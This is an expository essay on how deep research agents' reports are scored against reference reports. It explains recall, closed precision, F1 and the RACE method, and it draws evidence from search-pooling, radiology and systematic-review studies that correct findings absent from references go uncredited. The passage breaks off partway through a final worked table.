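# Crediting correct findings that a reference report does not contain

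## What a reference report is for, and what it can leave out

A deep research agent is a language model with search tools that answers a broad question by writing a long report with citations. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes its work as a loop in which the model thinks, calls a tool, cites a source or gives its answer, and search results become part of the text it works from next. People use such agents for literature surveys, business reports and policy proposals that would take a person hours of desk research.

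Developers need to score these reports to compare agents and to train them. One common way is to compare the report being scored, called the candidate report, with a reference report that an expert or a strong model has already written on the same question. This works well enough when the two cover the same material. It works less well when the candidate report contains additions, which are claims or pieces of analysis, true or false, that are not in the reference report. A true addition may be the most useful part of the candidate report, but a scorer who only looks for matches cannot tell it from a false one.

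### Why there is no answer key

A trivia question has one answer that a scorer can look up. For complex research questions, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers it "almost impossible" to establish a definitive ground truth. This is partly because such questions "admit many valid solutions" and often depend on sources that change, according to *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark with expert-written scoring criteria. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that two experts answering the same question will inevitably write different reports, possibly of equal quality.

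*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much reports of the same type differ in what they cover. It sorted 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into 99 types and listed the analytical questions that recur within each type. A single report covered only about half of its type's questions (the median across types was 54%). Some of these omissions are probably harmless, since reports of the same type concern different companies or policies and an analyst may have had good reason to skip a question. Still, if one of these reports is used as the standard, the standard will have the same omissions.

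Some research questions come close to having an answer key. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a report as a list of claims and compares it with a list of correct ones. One of its tasks is to name every animated film, excluding anime, that has a Tomatometer rating of at least 95% and runs between 80 and 85 minutes. The list of such films is finite, but for questions of this type the researchers still had to read through the agents' answers and add valid ones missing from their own list before they could compute final scores.

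### References, rubrics and nuggets

In preliminary experiments, Du and colleagues had a language model rate reports without a reference, and it tended to give uniformly high marks. They therefore had the model compare each candidate report with a reference report, a method they named RACE. A language model used this way is called the judge. The reference reports all came from a single system, Google's Gemini Deep Research, as it stood in April 2025.

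Other scorers break the expected content into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge applies one at a time. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) turned expert-written articles into 9,430 yes-or-no criteria for 132 tasks, about 71 per task, with more than 400 hours of expert review. Some rubrics allow half marks. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), the judge gives 1 if the report covers the key facts and details of a criterion, 0.5 if it covers only some of them, and 0 if it misses or contradicts them. Criteria can also cover reasoning. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), a training method for research agents, the judge's instructions separate factual criteria from logical ones, which a report meets only if it makes the required comparison or draws the required conclusion.

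References tie criteria to collected evidence, which helps a judge catch errors in what they cover. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) took reports on 750 questions and made a corrupted copy of each, replacing three to five facts with plausible falsehoods. Rubrics built from evidence scored the original above the copy in 93.87% of pairs, compared with 86.80% for rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone.

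The oldest of these devices is the nugget, a single fact that a good answer should contain. It dates from the 2003 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), one of a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) revived the method, using language models for much of the work. A person or a model first lists the nuggets and labels each one "vital" (a good answer must have it) or "okay" (worth having, but not essential). The list then serves as "an answer key" for every system's response.

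One of their questions was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The nuggets include the sale of slaves to European traders and the transport of captives to coastal forts. A sample answer also mentioned that the Kingdom of Dahomey grew rich through the slave trade and that some rulers spoke out against it. Neither point is on any nugget list for this question, so both are additions.

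The lists also differ from each other. A fully automatic list had 15 nuggets, and a list edited by human assessors had 18. Trading slaves for firearms was rated "vital" on the automatic list but "okay" on the edited one, and the sale of criminals and debtors appeared only on the edited list. The sample answer fully contained four of nine vital nuggets when a model marked it against the automatic list, but one of six when a human marked it against the edited list. Much of this difference disappears in averages. The two procedures ranked whole systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.783 (1 means the same order), but the average correlation on single questions was only 0.518.

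### Recall, precision and F1

Most scores of this kind combine two fractions. In the film question, suppose the reference list has 20 films and a report names 10, of which 8 are on the list.

Recall is the share of the reference's findings that the candidate contains, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Closed precision is the share of the candidate's claims that match the reference, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. It is called "closed" because any claim not in the reference counts as an error. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives about 53%. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so a report can't score high by naming one safe film or by naming every film ever made.

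Now suppose the two remaining films do meet all the conditions and the person who compiled the list overlooked them. Open precision, the share of the candidate's claims that are true by outside evidence whether or not the reference has them, is then 10 out of 10. Closed precision counted the two films as mistakes. Each is a false negative, a correct claim that the scorer rejects. Open precision avoids these errors, but somebody has to check the claims against outside evidence.

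### When the score is a reward

Scores matter more once a model learns from them. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) makes a group of attempts, called rollouts, at the same question, and each rollout gets a score, called the reward. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes group-based methods as the dominant approach where rewards are checkable, with Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the main example. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If four reports score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.5 and the adjusted rewards are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes the model more likely to write as it did in the last report and less likely to write as it did in the first. Shao and colleagues trained their research agent with a variant of GRPO,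 using a weighted rubric score as the main reward.

A report is therefore judged against other reports on the same question, and a high-quality report can still score below average if the rubric doesn't cover its merits. Random marking errors partly cancel over thousands of questions, but the errors caused by a rule that always ignores additions do not.

### What an addition can be

The simplest addition is further evidence for the same question, such as another study, another case, or a film missing from the list. The Dahomey example is of this kind. Everything in the reference remains correct, and the candidate report just contains more. When Java and colleagues built their questions on prior research, they found some closely related papers beyond those they had started from and added them to the list of correct answers.

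A reference report may also lack a correct finding because the finding is newer than the report, even if its author made no mistake. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives results from a September 2026 evaluation in which the judge still compared each report with the April 2025 references of Du and colleagues. Seventeen months hardly matter on many topics, but they matter a great deal on some. Ben Avraham and colleagues use the legal status of TikTok in the United States as an example of a question whose answer keeps changing. A newer finding can still be out of scope if the question sets its own date. One task in the LongCat evaluation was a review of portfolio management methods up to April 2024, so a method from 2026 would not belong in it.

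A correction is harder to handle, because it contradicts the reference. Under instructions like those in *DRBench Pro*, a report that contradicts a criterion gets 0 for it, which is the wrong score if the criterion itself is wrong. Experts do make mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims from AI-written reports on questions the specialists had proposed in their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and planted an error in four out of five of them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the claims with known answers correctly. They were checking other people's sentences under time pressure, and the errors were designed to be hard to spot, so the figure doesn't estimate how many errors an expert's own report contains. But the result makes it hard to treat a reference as correct just because an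 expert wrote or approved it.

The last kind is better analysis of the same facts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a report on an oil and gas producer that lists production, reserves and costs without comparing the firm with its peers or explaining whether its advantage can last. They write, "Including relevant facts is not the same as completing the relevant analysis." If that report is the reference and a candidate makes the comparison, the candidate is more useful, even though it may contain no new facts. Nobody can confirm from a web page that the comparison is good, so this kind needs a different sort of judgement from the others.

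The kinds overlap. A court ruling from last month is a newer fact, and if it overturns the reference's conclusion, it is also a correction.

Many additions deserve no credit, some because they are false. Huang and colleagues catalogued the ways research reports go wrong, including invented references, citations to the wrong source, reversed cause and effect, and findings stretched beyond the field they came from. Many of these errors look like discoveries until someone checks them.

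Some correct findings that a reference report does not contain are irrelevant to the question. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) report from an initial reading of system outputs that deep research systems strayed off-topic more often than they made things up. The benchmark they study, a set of computer science questions, therefore measures answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that directly address the question. If graders checked only whether statements were true, a report could earn credit for any number of irrelevant ones.

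Repetition is the remaining problem. In the LongCat system, separate agents write the sections of a report in parallel, and in its portfolio report, two draft sections used the same 1992 finding by the economists Fama and French, that a stock's sensitivity to the market does not explain its average return. The finding was legitimate evidence in both sections, and an editing step kept the full treatment in one and a brief mention in the other. A scorer who counts sentences would have counted the finding twice. When Du and colleagues check citations, they keep only one of several statements that report the same fact from the same page.

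### Two reports on one question

A small example lets us compare scoring rules. A reference report has 8 findings, all true. Report A contains 7 of them and nothing else. Report B contains 5 of them and makes 5 further claims, of which 1 is false and 4 are true, relevant and distinct from one another.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference findings present | 7 | 5 |
| Reference findings missing | 1 | 3 |
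| True additions | 0 | 4 |
| False additions | 0 | 1 |

If every finding is equally important, a reader learns seven true things from A, and nine true things from B along with a falsehood that looks like the rest. Whether B is better then depends on how much harm the falsehood does. In practice, findings are rarely equally important. If the three that B misses are the vital ones, A is probably the better report, however good B's additions are. If those three are minor, and one of B's additions is the recent ruling that settles the question, B is much better.

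Before any checking, the scorer knows less than the table shows. The scorer can see that Report B contains five claims the reference lacks, but not which of them is false.

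## How common scoring rules treat an addition

Recall avoids this problem by leaving the five claims out of the calculation. Report A contains 7 of the reference's 8 findings, so it scores 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875. Report B contains 5 of them and scores 0.625. B's five additions, four true and one false, don't affect its score, which would be the same if all five were false or left out.

### Criteria that contain the answer

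*DeepResearch Bench II* scores a report by the share of yes-or-no criteria it passes. Li and colleagues want each criterion to contain the answer. In one of their examples, a report passes only if it attributes the loss of labor in small cities to a mismatch in job structure. They advise against the looser wording "gave reasons for labor loss". A report that correctly attributed the loss to housing costs instead would pass the looser criterion but fail the strict one.

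Strict scoring is reasonable because a judge that can't look things up often can't determine whether a stated reason is correct. Li and colleagues cite a medical benchmark in which one criterion requires a brief description of the common causes of muscle weakness in infants. A judge that lacks this knowledge will accept a wrong list. If the criterion states the causes, the judge only has to check whether the report contains them. But the judge then rejects true reasons that the expert left out, along with false ones.

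Li and colleagues also test each set of criteria on the expert article it came from. If the article passes fewer than 90% of the criteria for information recall or for analysis, a model rewrites the set. This test catches criteria that the model invented, but not findings missing from both the article and the criteria, because the article can pass without them.

In the original tests, OpenAI's Deep Research did best, passing 45.4% of all criteria and 40.0% of those for information recall. By September 2026, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gave 51.35% and 46.42% for its own system. Much of what the systems' reports miss is probably important, since the expert reviewers tried to keep only criteria that the task needs. But the scores don't measure how many correct findings the systems' reports contained that the expert articles did not. Newer findings are a smaller problem here,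 because tasks on fast-moving topics state the period the report should cover.

### Closed precision and F1

Closed precision counts every addition as an error. All 7 of Report A's claims match the reference, so its closed precision is 1.0. Report B makes 10 claims and 5 match, so it gets 0.5. The table also includes a third report, which is Report B with all five additions deleted.

| | Report A | Report B | B without its additions |
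|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Closed precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The last row is easier to understand if we rewrite F1 as 2 × matches ÷ (claims in the candidate + findings in the reference). For Report B, that is 10 ÷ 18. Each addition increases the denominator by one without changing the numerator, so it lowers the score whether or not it is true. Cutting four true findings and one false one would raise Report B's F1 from 0.56 to 0.77.

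This arithmetic is fine if the reference is complete, but it causes problems when people apply it to references that nobody believes are complete.

### Sources outside a survey's bibliography

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ReportBench*, applied recall and closed precision to sources instead of findings. They chose 100 published literature surveys and, for each one, had a language model write a question that the survey would answer. Research agents then wrote reports on these questions. Recall was the share of the survey's bibliography that the agent cited, and precision was the share of the agent's references that appeared in that bibliography.

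Each question limited agents to papers from before a cutoff date that matched the survey, such as April 2025. Without this limit, newer papers would have counted against an agent. The questions also included an instruction not to cite the survey itself, because some models had ignored the date and retrieved it.

OpenAI's Deep Research cited about 10 sources per report with a precision of 0.385. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited about 32 with a precision of 0.145. An average OpenAI report therefore had roughly four matches and six unmatched sources, while an average Gemini report had roughly five matches and 28 unmatched sources. Recall was very low for both (0.033 and 0.036), since the surveys cited 153 works on average.

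*ReportBench* interprets precision as the share of references that are relevant, and concludes that Gemini cites too much. But the precision score only compares titles, so a relevant paper left out of the survey by oversight or for lack of space counts the same as a useless one. Gemini may well cite too much, since it would be surprising if all twenty-eight unmatched sources were good.

The benchmark treats recall as a secondary signal, partly because many of the 153 citations support the same or overlapping statements. But if several papers support one statement, an agent can easily cite a good paper that isn't in the bibliography, and closed precision will count that as an error. The benchmark avoids this problem for statements by checking them against web pages instead of the survey, so a true statement that the survey lacks isn't penalized.

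### How RACE works

In RACE, the method that Du and colleagues introduced with *DeepResearch Bench*, a judge derives criteria from the question and marks both the candidate and the reference report against them. RACE does not list the reference's findings or match the candidate's findings to them.

RACE starts with four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. For each question, the judge weights these dimensions several times, and RACE uses the average weights. In one example, about whether to invest in charging stations for electric cars in the suburbs, the weights are 0.35 for insight, 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability.

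The judge then writes criteria for each dimension, with weights that sum to 1 within the dimension. In another example, the question is how remote work affects commercial property in large US cities, and the criteria for comprehensiveness include the effects on offices, shops and industrial space (0.20), trends in remote work (0.15) and differences between cities (0.15).

Before the marking, a model strips out citations and reference lists, because long citation formats can distort the marks. The judge reads the two reports together and gives each of them 0 to 10 points on every criterion. Weighted averages of these marks produce one number for the candidate, S_tgt, and one for the reference, S_ref. The final score is

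S_tgt ÷ (S_tgt + S_ref).

Two equally good reports get 0.5. Published results multiply this score by 100, so an average above 50 means the judge rated the system's reports higher than the references on average.

### What an addition can earn under RACE

This procedure can credit an addition under any criterion that the addition helps to satisfy. It does not automatically ignore an addition or count it as an error. The judge's instructions for comprehensiveness include the breadth, depth and relevance of the information. An addition probably has its best chance of credit under insight, where the instructions include the originality and value of the analysis. In the earlier example of the oil and gas producer, a candidate that makes the missing comparison should get higher marks on an insight criterion about competitive position.

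How much is that worth? If we hold S_ref fixed and differentiate the final score with respect to S_tgt, we get

S_ref ÷ (S_tgt + S_ref)².

This is the gain in final score for each extra point of S_tgt. Suppose both reports score 8 out of 10 on every criterion. The gain is then 8 ÷ 256, or about 0.031 per point. If an excellent addition raises the candidate from 8 to 10 on a criterion with 5% of the total weight, S_tgt rises by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, to 8.1, and the final score rises from 0.500 to 8.1 ÷ 16.1 = 0.503. (With the weights in the charging example, a criterion that makes up 15% of insight has about 5% of the total weight.)

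On the published scale, the addition raises the score from 50.0 to 50.3. The gaps between leading systems are just as small. In the LongCat evaluation, the top system beat the next one by 0.30 points, 55.25 to 54.95. An addition of this quality in every one of the second system's reports could have closed the gap. An addition to only one of the benchmark's 100 reports would have raised its average by 0.003.

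The example assumes that the reference's mark stays fixed, but in practice it may change. The judge compares the reports as it marks them, so a striking addition could make the reference look incomplete. If the judge also lowered the reference from 8 to 7 on that criterion, the candidate would score 0.505 instead of 0.503.

Each criterion also has a maximum score of 10, so an addition earns nothing where the candidate already has full marks. A candidate with 10 on every criterion, compared with a reference with 8 on every criterion, gets 10 ÷ (10 + 8), or 55.6 on the published scale.

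How these rules treat an addition doesn't depend on whether it is true. The judge works only from the text of the two reports, with the citations removed. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well language models judge research reports, found that dense tables and figures often lead judges to overlook whether the data is correct. Report B's false claim could therefore earn as much credit as one of its true ones, particularly if it includes numbers.

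Du and colleagues have a separate citation score that needs no reference report. It counts the distinct statements in a report that are supported by the page they cite, so additions count in full. Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 such statements per report, compared with 41 for OpenAI's Deep Research. But this count isn't part of the RACE score. The LongCat report gives no results for it and notes that it depends on a report's length.

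### Why use a reference at all

The main reason for RACE to keep the reference, rather than publish S_tgt alone, is that models gave uniformly high marks to reports in isolation. *DeepResearch RewardBench* provides newer evidence of this problem. When its judges scored reports one at a time, they often tied or misordered reports of clearly different quality. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of placing a whole report on an absolute scale with nothing to compare it to.

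Du and colleagues also compared RACE's scores with expert ratings on 50 tasks in Chinese. Three experts per task rated reports from four agents. RACE gave the higher score to the same report as the experts in 71.33% of pairs. Without the reference, agreement fell to 66.56%. The experts agreed with each other 68.44% of the time, so RACE agreed with them about as often as another expert would have.

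The reported correlation between RACE's average scores for whole systems and the experts' scores is even more impressive, at 0.995. But only four systems were compared, and simply asking the judge for a score gave a correlation of 0.989, so the comparison of pairs is better evidence.

The experts spent about an hour and a half on each set of four reports, or a little over 20 minutes per report. That is enough time to form a view of a report, but hardly enough to check every unfamiliar claim in it. So the study supports RACE as a predictor of which report an expert will prefer, but it doesn't show whether a true addition scores better than a false one.

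These arguments also don't require the reference to be complete. In RACE the reference helps the judge use the scale, and an incomplete report can do that. If the reference lacks an important finding, its own score, S_ref, should be lower, which raises every candidate's final score on that question. For any fixed S_ref, the final score ranks candidates in the same order as S_tgt. Under recall or closed precision, the same gap hurts exactly those candidates that contain the missing finding.

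### References from April 2025

When Du and colleagues published their results, every system averaged below 50. Gemini Deep Research scored highest, at 48.88, which is unsurprising because the same product had written the references. The other three deep research agents scored between 40 and 47. The reference was usually better than the candidate report, so it made sense to measure how close the candidate came to it.

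The OPPO AI Agent Team's *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) built on the same approach. It added more detailed requirements to the tasks and again used Gemini 2.5 Pro references. It warns that RACE measures relative quality, so scores from different benchmarks shouldn't be compared.

By September 2026, the reference had become the weaker report on average. The LongCat evaluation kept the April 2025 references, criteria and weights but used a newer judge, GPT-5.5. All four systems averaged above 50, from 50.21 for Gemini to 55.25 for LongCat. Because the judge changed, we can't subtract the old scores from the new ones. When a candidate differs from a weaker reference, the difference is more likely to be an improvement, so the small gains in the worked example matter more than they did in 2025.

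### A test with outdated reports

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested what happens to RACE scores when a report is out of date. They picked 20 questions with fast-changing answers, such as the state of the war in Sudan and the supply of weight-loss drugs. An open-source research agent wrote three reports on each. One used information up to December 2025, one used only information available before January 2025, and one used only information available before January 2024. The researchers enforced these limits by including them in the agent's instructions and removing later pages from its search results.

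They compared RACE with their own checklist. An agent with web search builds the checklist by researching the question, listing the facts that a complete answer needs, and turning each into a yes-or-no question. A judge then checks the report against the list, and the score is the percentage of questions answered yes. Human annotators rated these checklists 0.92 out of 1 for relevance, clarity and ease of verification, compared with 0.79 for checklists that a model wrote without research.

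| Information up to | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight | Researched checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50.02 | 50.54 | 79.35 |
| January 2025 | 50.04 | 48.78 | 44.80 |
| January 2024 | 44.81 | 41.68 | 22.34 |

Losing almost a year of news left RACE's average comprehensiveness score unchanged and lowered its insight score by less than two points, while the checklist score fell by almost 35 points. Losing a second year changed the RACE scores, but much less than the checklist score.

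The results for single questions are less consistent. The January 2025 report scored higher than the current one on comprehensiveness for 10 of the 20 questions, about what chance would produce. On a question about the US Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, it scored 79.21 and the current one 48.34. Without that question, the current reports lead by 1.6 points on average, so the near-perfect tie in the table is partly luck. Some of the reversals are hard to defend. On a question about the current leadership of the Catholic Church, the report with information up to January 2024 scored 55.75 and the current one 48.29, although the Church had elected a new pope in between and the checklist gave the older report zero.

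The TikTok question helps to explain this. It was a request for an update on the app's legal status in the United States, in particular how close its owner, ByteDance, was to the deadline for selling the US business. The RACE criteria cover whether the report identifies the law, gives the deadline and the conditions for an extension, and discusses the lawsuits and the obstacles to a sale. A report from early 2025 could meet all of these criteria while giving a deadline that had long since passed. The checklist covers whether the report gives the deadline as January 23, 2026, and whether it mentions the joint venture deal that ByteDance signed in mid-December 2025. The January 2025 report scored 51.67 for comprehensiveness under RACE, and the current one scored 48.61. Their checklist scores were 50.00 and 95.83.

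It would be easy to conclude from this that RACE penalizes new information. The test doesn't show that. If it did, the current reports should have scored consistently lower, and on average they tied on comprehensiveness and came out slightly ahead on insight. What RACE failed to do was reward newness. That is closer to what recall does with an addition than to what closed precision does. (The same paper found RACE only weakly sensitive to flawed reasoning as well, and found that the citation score missed false claims with a supporting source.)

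The researchers also varied the age of the candidate reports but not the references. The September 2026 evaluation instead pairs current candidates with an old reference. A judge without search tools may find two different deadlines for the same sale and be unable to tell which is right. It might choose the newer date or the one in the reference.

An old report was bound to fail many of the checklist's questions because they come from current sources, so the steep fall in the checklist score is less impressive than it looks. The checklist also measures recall, so a true finding that the agent didn't come across in its research gets no credit, just like a finding outside an expert's reference. The checklist itself also goes out of date. One item on the TikTok list requires the report to say that about 31 days remain until the deadline, so a report from January 10, 2026 that correctly said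 13 days would fail it.

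## How often correct findings lie outside the reference

How much harm these rules do depends on how many correct findings the reference lacks. Closed precision is a reasonable shortcut if the reference lacks one in a hundred, but a poor guide to accuracy if it lacks half. Much of the evidence comes from document search, where researchers have worried about a version of this problem since at least the 1990s.

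### Unlabeled documents in search tests

To test a search system, researchers need a set of queries and labels for the documents that are relevant to each one. They can't label every pair of query and document because there are too many. For example, the search test in *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), which covers maternal and newborn health, has 3,185 queries and 63,650 passages, or more than 200 million pairs.

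Researchers therefore use pooling. They run several search systems, combine the top results into a pool, and label only the documents in it. For the first 200 queries in *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a multilingual test collection, baseline systems contributed their top 25 documents and other systems their top 50. When researchers later score a new system, they usually treat every document outside the pool as irrelevant, much as closed precision counts an addition as an error.

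*mamaretrieval* reports that its first pool contained only about half of the relevant passages known after a second round of labeling. A wider pool, with the top 20 results from five systems, contained about 99% of them. The 99% figure doesn't account for relevant passages that no system ranked in its top 20, because it counts only passages found in the two rounds.

The harm varies by collection. For each of six families of search models, *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) treated the documents that only that family had contributed to the pool as irrelevant. This reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems on one collection, 8 on another and 1 on a third. It reversed none on a fourth, probably because the families there had found mostly the same documents.

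### Stronger systems and missing labels

In *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained a model that reorders search results and reasons in writing about each passage before judging its relevance. It scored well below older models on a test set from TREC 2019. Many of its top results had no label, so the researchers labeled them and rechecked the results that the existing labels marked as wrong. They did this for the top 10 results on every query, or 430 results per model.

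| Model | Unlabeled results | Of these, relevant | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoT5-3B | 38 | 19 (50%) | 72.0 | 74.8 |
| RankLLaMA-13B | 17 | 12 (71%) | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Rank1-7B | 71 | 61 (86%) | 66.1 | 78.6 |
| Rank1-14B | 76 | 66 (87%) | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Rank1-32B | 78 | 69 (88%) | 66.0 | 80.1 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and give more credit for relevant results near the top of the list. All three Rank1 models scored below both older models before the new labels and above them afterwards. Relevant but unlabeled results made up about 3% of RankLLaMA-13B's 430 results and 16% of Rank1-32B's.

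Because of mistakes in the existing labels, the researchers corrected between 5% and 7% of each model's results, and the share was similar for strong and weak models. Wrong labels therefore lowered every model's score by about the same amount, while missing labels mostly lowered the scores of the new ones.

The counts are small, and Weller and colleagues labeled the documents themselves, for a comparison that included their own models. Outside assessors might have accepted fewer than 88% of the documents. But the difference in unlabeled results, 17 against 78, doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of relevance.

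In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested a shortcut for scoring systems that should decline to answer when their search results don't contain the answer. The shortcut assumes that the answer is absent whenever the results include no "gold" document, meaning one that the benchmark labels as relevant. They used 858 questions and four search methods, and a language model judged whether the top five documents for each question supported the core of the reference answer.

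Among the result sets without a gold document, 28% still contained the answer with the weakest search method, and 45%, 68% and 72% did with the three stronger methods. For example, one question was why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The search returned a passage explaining that the meter uses an enzyme specific to glucose, but the benchmark labels this passage irrelevant. Under the shortcut, a system that answered correctly from the passage would be marked wrong, and one that declined to answer would be marked right.

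The number of scoring errors fell even though the percentage rose from 28% to 72%. The shortcut wrongly counted 173 result sets as lacking the answer with the weakest method and about 114 with the strongest, because the strongest method found a gold document more often. The number of result sets that had no gold document and really lacked the answer fell much more, from 375 to about 13, so most of the strongest method's apparent failures were scoring errors.

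The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Six other labelers, including a model that checked a sample blind, found the same trend but gave different rates. Near-copies of gold documents, which can be counted without a judge, appeared in 1.6% of the weakest method's result sets without a gold document and in 16.4% of the third method's. On a second benchmark, where people had chosen the relevant passages, the share of such sets that contained the answer rose from 23% to about 40%. The figure on the first benchmark may be higher partly because its creators had added documents that resembled the right ones but were supposed to be irrelevant, and many of these turned out to contain the answer.

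### From documents to findings

None of these percentages estimates how many true findings a reference report lacks. In Kochergin and Konovalov's test, the unlabeled document supports the same answer as the labeled one, so retrieving it is closer to citing a good paper outside a survey's bibliography than to reporting something new. Relevant documents also repeat each other. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoverageBench* that a system can retrieve ten highly relevant documents that all discuss the same aspect of a query.

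Samuel and colleagues describe a 2025 TREC task in which systems wrote reports from documents in four languages. People then drew up 8 to 20 nuggets per question, using documents pooled from the systems' submissions. A later system that finds an important document the earlier ones all missed may report a fact that no nugget covers.

That pool combined the work of several systems, but a reference report usually has one author, human or machine, so it could easily have larger gaps. However, the author may have left something out on purpose, whereas a document outside a pool is unlabeled only because nobody looked at it.

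### What one expert report leaves out

Wang and colleagues' finding is closer to the case of interest: a single financial report covers a median of 54% of the questions that recur in reports of its type. But these are broad analytical questions, not facts. A language model listed the questions that each report answers, then merged similar questions from reports on different companies or policies. A question normally needed support from at least three reports to stay on the list. For example, one report on an oil and gas producer might discuss the quality of its gas field, and another might discuss a rival's sales network. Both count as answering the question of what gives the firm an advantage over its peers and whether the advantage can last. Of the 21 reports in that group, 14 address this question.

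The 54% therefore does not measure whether a report's answers are correct or how many facts support them. Coverage also varied widely by type of report, with a median of 73% for reports on a single company and 33% for retrospective reviews. Longer reports covered more, but even the longest third covered only 63%.

Each report contributed to the list it was measured against, but when Wang and colleagues removed each report's own contribution, the median fell only to 53%. The merging of questions is a bigger concern. The first author checked a sample of 297 matches between the reports' questions and the merged ones, and found that 78% were faithful, 15% were partly faithful and 7% were wrong.

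About 45% of the questions appear in only a minority of the reports of their type, and the researchers screened these questions for analytical depth. A typical one appears in 28% of the reports. A single reference report will therefore probably lack many of the deeper analyses that a good candidate might contain.

Three reports together covered 79% of the questions on average, and ten covered 96%. Since the list of questions came from the same collection of reports, these figures measure how quickly expert reports start to repeat each other. Ten reports may still leave out parts of a subject.

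The choice of reference also affected how ten research agents scored. Wang and colleagues repeatedly picked one report of each type at random and rescored the agents on only the questions in those reports. The top agent changed in 24% of these draws, compared with 7% when they used the same number of randomly chosen questions.

A narrower reference could also raise scores. When the researchers kept only the questions from the report that had inspired each task, the agents' average score rose by 10.5 points. This was partly because these questions were more often the common ones, which agents answer better. The task wording may also have steered agents towards what that report emphasized. So an incomplete reference doesn't always make agents look worse, because recall can leave out their omissions as well as their additions.

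### Radiology reports and the X-ray itself

Comparing a candidate report with a reference can't reveal a finding that both omit. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in radiology, where researchers often score a generated report against the one a radiologist wrote.

Radiology findings are easier to check than answers to most research questions, because the evidence fits in one image. Schwartz and colleagues used 100 chest X-ray studies, each with the original radiologist's report and a model-generated report. Two other radiologists graded all 200 reports against the X-rays. They saw each pair of reports in random order, without labels, and recorded any finding visible on the X-ray but missing from the report.

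If the generated report mentions a small fluid collection that the human report lacks, closed precision counts the mention as an error. A radiologist with the X-ray can check whether the fluid is there and, if it is, record an omission in the human report instead.

The published results compare rankings and don't include the number of omissions in the human reports, so we can't use them to work out how often the reference was incomplete. They do suggest that experts find it hard to agree on omissions. When the two radiologists ranked the human and generated reports for the same X-ray by omissions, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.386, where 1 would be full agreement and 0 no association. Experts judging what a long research report leaves out would have far more evidence to search, and I see no reason to expect them to agree more closely.

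Schwartz and colleagues also built an automatic score that uses the X-ray instead of a reference report. In a larger set of 500 studies, the radiologist's report scored higher than one from the model MAIRA-2 about 66% of the time. The score is imperfect, but this result is consistent with the view that the human report is usually, though not always, better.

### Studies that systematic reviews lack

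A systematic review is a stricter test of expert coverage, because its authors try to find every study that meets stated criteria. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a conference abstract by Cao from May 2026, describes otto-SR, a language-model workflow that screens studies and extracts their data. The workflow reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for careful reviews of medical evidence. It screened 146,276 citations and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews.

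With the extra studies included, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost significance. According to the preprint of the same title, two people reviewed every discrepancy, so the total doesn't depend on the model's judgment alone.

If all 64 original studies are among the 114, the reviews contained about 56% of the eligible evidence. But otto-SR was also updating the reviews, and some of the extra studies may have appeared after the originals, so this result doesn't establish that experts overlook almost half of the evidence. infoDOCKET (2025) carried an earlier abstract that gives a median of 2 eligible studies per review that the original authors had likely missed. For a benchmark with an old reference, it hardly matters whether a study was missed or is newer, since the reference lacks it either way.

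Other estimates of human error are much lower. *The emergence of Large Language Models (LLM) as a tool* (2024) cites research in which pairs of screeners missed up to 3% of relevant citations and single screeners up to 13%. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* reviewed three earlier studies and found that single screeners caught between 47% and 90% of eligible studies, while pairs missed an estimated 0 to 1%.

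These low rates are for screening, when people read through a list of search results, so they don't count studies that the search failed to return. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, a standard Cochrane search filter for randomized trials missed one article that a GPT model found by assessing every title and abstract. The estimate for pairs also has the same limitation as in radiology. It counts only eligible studies that somebody had identified, so a study that everyone overlooked could not count as missed.

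Most reference reports are written with less care than a Cochrane review. Their writers rarely try to find every relevant study, and often no second person checks for omissions. If even Cochrane reviews can lack eligible studies, ordinary reference reports probably lack more.

### Why the problem grows as systems improve

Suppose a question has 20 true and relevant findings, and the reference contains 10 of them. An early agent and a later one answer the question, with these invented results:

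| | Early agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference findings present | 4 | 8 |
| True additions | 2 | 6 |
| False additions | 6 | 1 |
| Share of additions that are true | 25% | 86% |
| Closed precision | 33% | 53% |
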